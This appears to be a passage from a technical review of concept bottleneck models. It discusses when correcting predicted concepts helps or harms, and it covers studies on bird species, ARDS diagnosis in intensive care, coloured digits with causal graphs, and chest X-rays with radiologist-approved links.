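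The paper, co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that correcting a concept can increase error even when leakage is benign. For any concept error rate p below one half, it constructs a case in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by the entropy of p, which approaches zero as errors become rarer. Correcting the concept can still raise the average squared error by any amount. The label predictor has learned how predicted concepts, including wrong ones, relate to the side channel, and a correction changes the concept but leaves the side channel as it was. In leakage poisoning, an unfamiliar image disrupts the label predictor, whereas here the correction itself produces the unfamiliar combination. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that localisation and sufficiency can't guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

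The bird experiment used 80 different lists of 50 concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction for each model. Training with the loss for fully corrected concepts made the end point safe on average. Yet 91.2% of the sequences still passed through at least one state that was worse than making no correction at all. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every step that increases the loss,

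L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))],

where ℓ(S) is the loss on one image after correcting S, and i is the next concept to be corrected. The share of sequences with a harmful state fell to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The problem was smaller than these percentages suggest, because a sequence of 50 corrections counts as harmful if the average loss rises even slightly above its starting point at any stage. The largest rise in a sequence averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty was added and 0.0004 after. For comparison, correcting all the concepts in a model trained without either loss raised the average loss by 0.0198. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what determines the species, which is a concern for medical uses. The experiments didn't test a distribution shift, and the new penalty is designed not to change the concept predictions, so it can't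 remove spurious correlations that those predictions rely on.

### Correcting related concepts together

Another approach lets one correction adjust other concepts too. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests this on data from 1,953 intensive care patients. The task was to diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure in critically ill patients. A plain bottleneck predicted 14 concepts, mostly scores for how badly an organ was failing, from measurements such as blood pressure and urine output. A second version also received eight concepts that a language model had extracted from clinical notes, including pneumonia and heart failure.

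When someone corrects concept k, every other concept j changes by

Corr(cⱼ, cₖ) · (new cₖ − predicted cₖ).

If two scores have a correlation of 0.6, raising one by 0.5 raises the other by 0.3. The table shows how many misclassifications each kind of correction fixed. Because true values are seldom available in practice, the researchers also tried replacing each concept's value with its mean or median in the training data.

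| Model | Replacement | Concepts corrected separately | Correlated concepts adjusted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | True value | 64 of 123 | 80 of 123 |
| Plain bottleneck | Mean | 66 of 123 | 68 of 123 |
| Plain bottleneck | Median | 64 of 123 | 73 of 123 |
| With concepts from notes | True value | 63 of 77 | 77 of 77 |
| With concepts from notes | Mean | 27 of 77 | 48 of 77 |
| With concepts from notes | Median | 27 of 77 | 52 of 77 |

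When the researchers corrected concepts separately in the plain bottleneck, replacing values with the training mean fixed slightly more errors than replacing them with the true values, although the true values fixed more when correlated concepts changed too. The mean contains no information about the individual patient, so many of the replacements that used it probably worked by pushing a borderline prediction over to the correct diagnosis. The counts include only patients whom the model had misclassified, so we can't tell from them how many correct diagnoses the same changes would have made wrong. The researchers also chose the three concepts to correct by how many errors each had fixed on its own, which favours the method.

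In the worked case above, spur and scanner had a correlation of 1, so using the formula to correct "bone spur" to 1 would also set "mobile scanner" to 1 and produce the right grade from a false value. In other patients, the formula introduces errors. For example, if spurs and narrowing usually occur together, removing a wrongly predicted spur also lowers a correct value for narrowing. The correlations come from the training patients and may differ at a new hospital.

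Narain and colleagues tested a shift in patient population, but without any corrections. On 50 further patients with a somewhat different ethnic mix and fewer cases of ARDS, the version with notes was right 80% of the time and the plain bottleneck 68%, a difference of six patients. They attribute the gain partly to less reliance on shortcuts, arguing that the notes were written independently of the labels. But the clinician who assigned the labels had read the notes, and one of the eight added concepts is the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS. The gain may therefore have come from giving the model the evidence behind the label, which is useful for labelling old records but doesn't show that the model avoids shortcuts.

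### Coloured digits and a causal graph

Corrections can't help with a spurious concept as long as the label predictor uses it, so some researchers change which concepts it may use. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts and the label in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The model computes each variable from its direct causes only,

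Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ,

where j runs over the causes of i. A further network calculates the weights θ afresh for every image. To build the graph, a search algorithm looks for links in the data, and a language model with access to relevant documents decides which of the links that the data leave without a direction are causal and which to discard.

The idea was tested on handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was odd or even, and the concepts were the digit and its colour. All the odd digits were green in the training images, while all the even digits were green in the test images. The search algorithm found the link between colour and label, and the language model removed it.

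Without corrected concept values, every model failed on the test images, including the causal one. When the experimenters supplied the true digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. Supplying the true colour helped none of them, as the worked case predicts for a spurious concept. A network can easily recognise green, so the colour value was probably already right, and the causal model no longer linked colour to the label.

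The graph changed the label predictor but not the part of the network that processes the image, which had learned from data where colour indicated whether a digit was odd. The improvement therefore needed both a sound link from digit to label and a person to supply the digit. About one in ten predictions were still wrong, which is puzzling because the true digit fully determines the answer. One possible reason is that the weights θ depend on the image, so an unfamiliar colour can affect the calculation even when the digit is right. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that the image-processing network may fail on unfamiliar data and cause the causal part to fail too.

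Colour and parity are also an unusually easy pair for a language model to judge. On a patient-monitoring dataset whose true graph has 46 links, the language model only reduced the wrong links from 13 to 10. On a weather dataset with 66 links, it corrected none of the 22 wrong links. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the causal model was 80.5% accurate, compared with 76.6% for a bottleneck with a linear label predictor, but that test involved no shift.

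### Links approved by a radiologist

For chest X-rays, a radiologist can decide which links make sense. The model by Rafferty and colleagues (May 2026), mentioned earlier for its approved links, covers 11 findings and six labels, and it reasons from disease to finding. If y is the set of diseases present, the probability of finding k is

P(cₖ = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · Πⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ),

where the product runs over the diseases in y. Here ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to the finding, and λₖ allows for findings that none of the diseases explains. Bayes' rule then turns the predicted findings into probabilities for each disease. Where the radiologist saw no connection, η stays at zero.

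The restriction removed some strange links. A version without it learned a link of strength 0.46 from collapsed lung to "unremarkable". The findings come from phrases in radiology reports, so a report that describes a collapsed lung but calls the heart unremarkable could produce such a link. Rafferty and colleagues also found that the approved links gave better-calibrated probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.008 versus 0.025 for an earlier bottleneck that used a decision tree. They didn't test corrections or a distribution shift, and they left testing on external datasets to future work.

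An approved link also passes on any spurious correlation in its finding. For example, the radiologist linked "absent lung markings" strongly to a collapsed lung. If η = 0.7, λ = 0.05 and 5% of patients have the condition, the finding alone raises the probability of a collapsed lung from 5% to 43%. The probability would rise by the same amount if the detector had responded to a chest drain instead of the lung.
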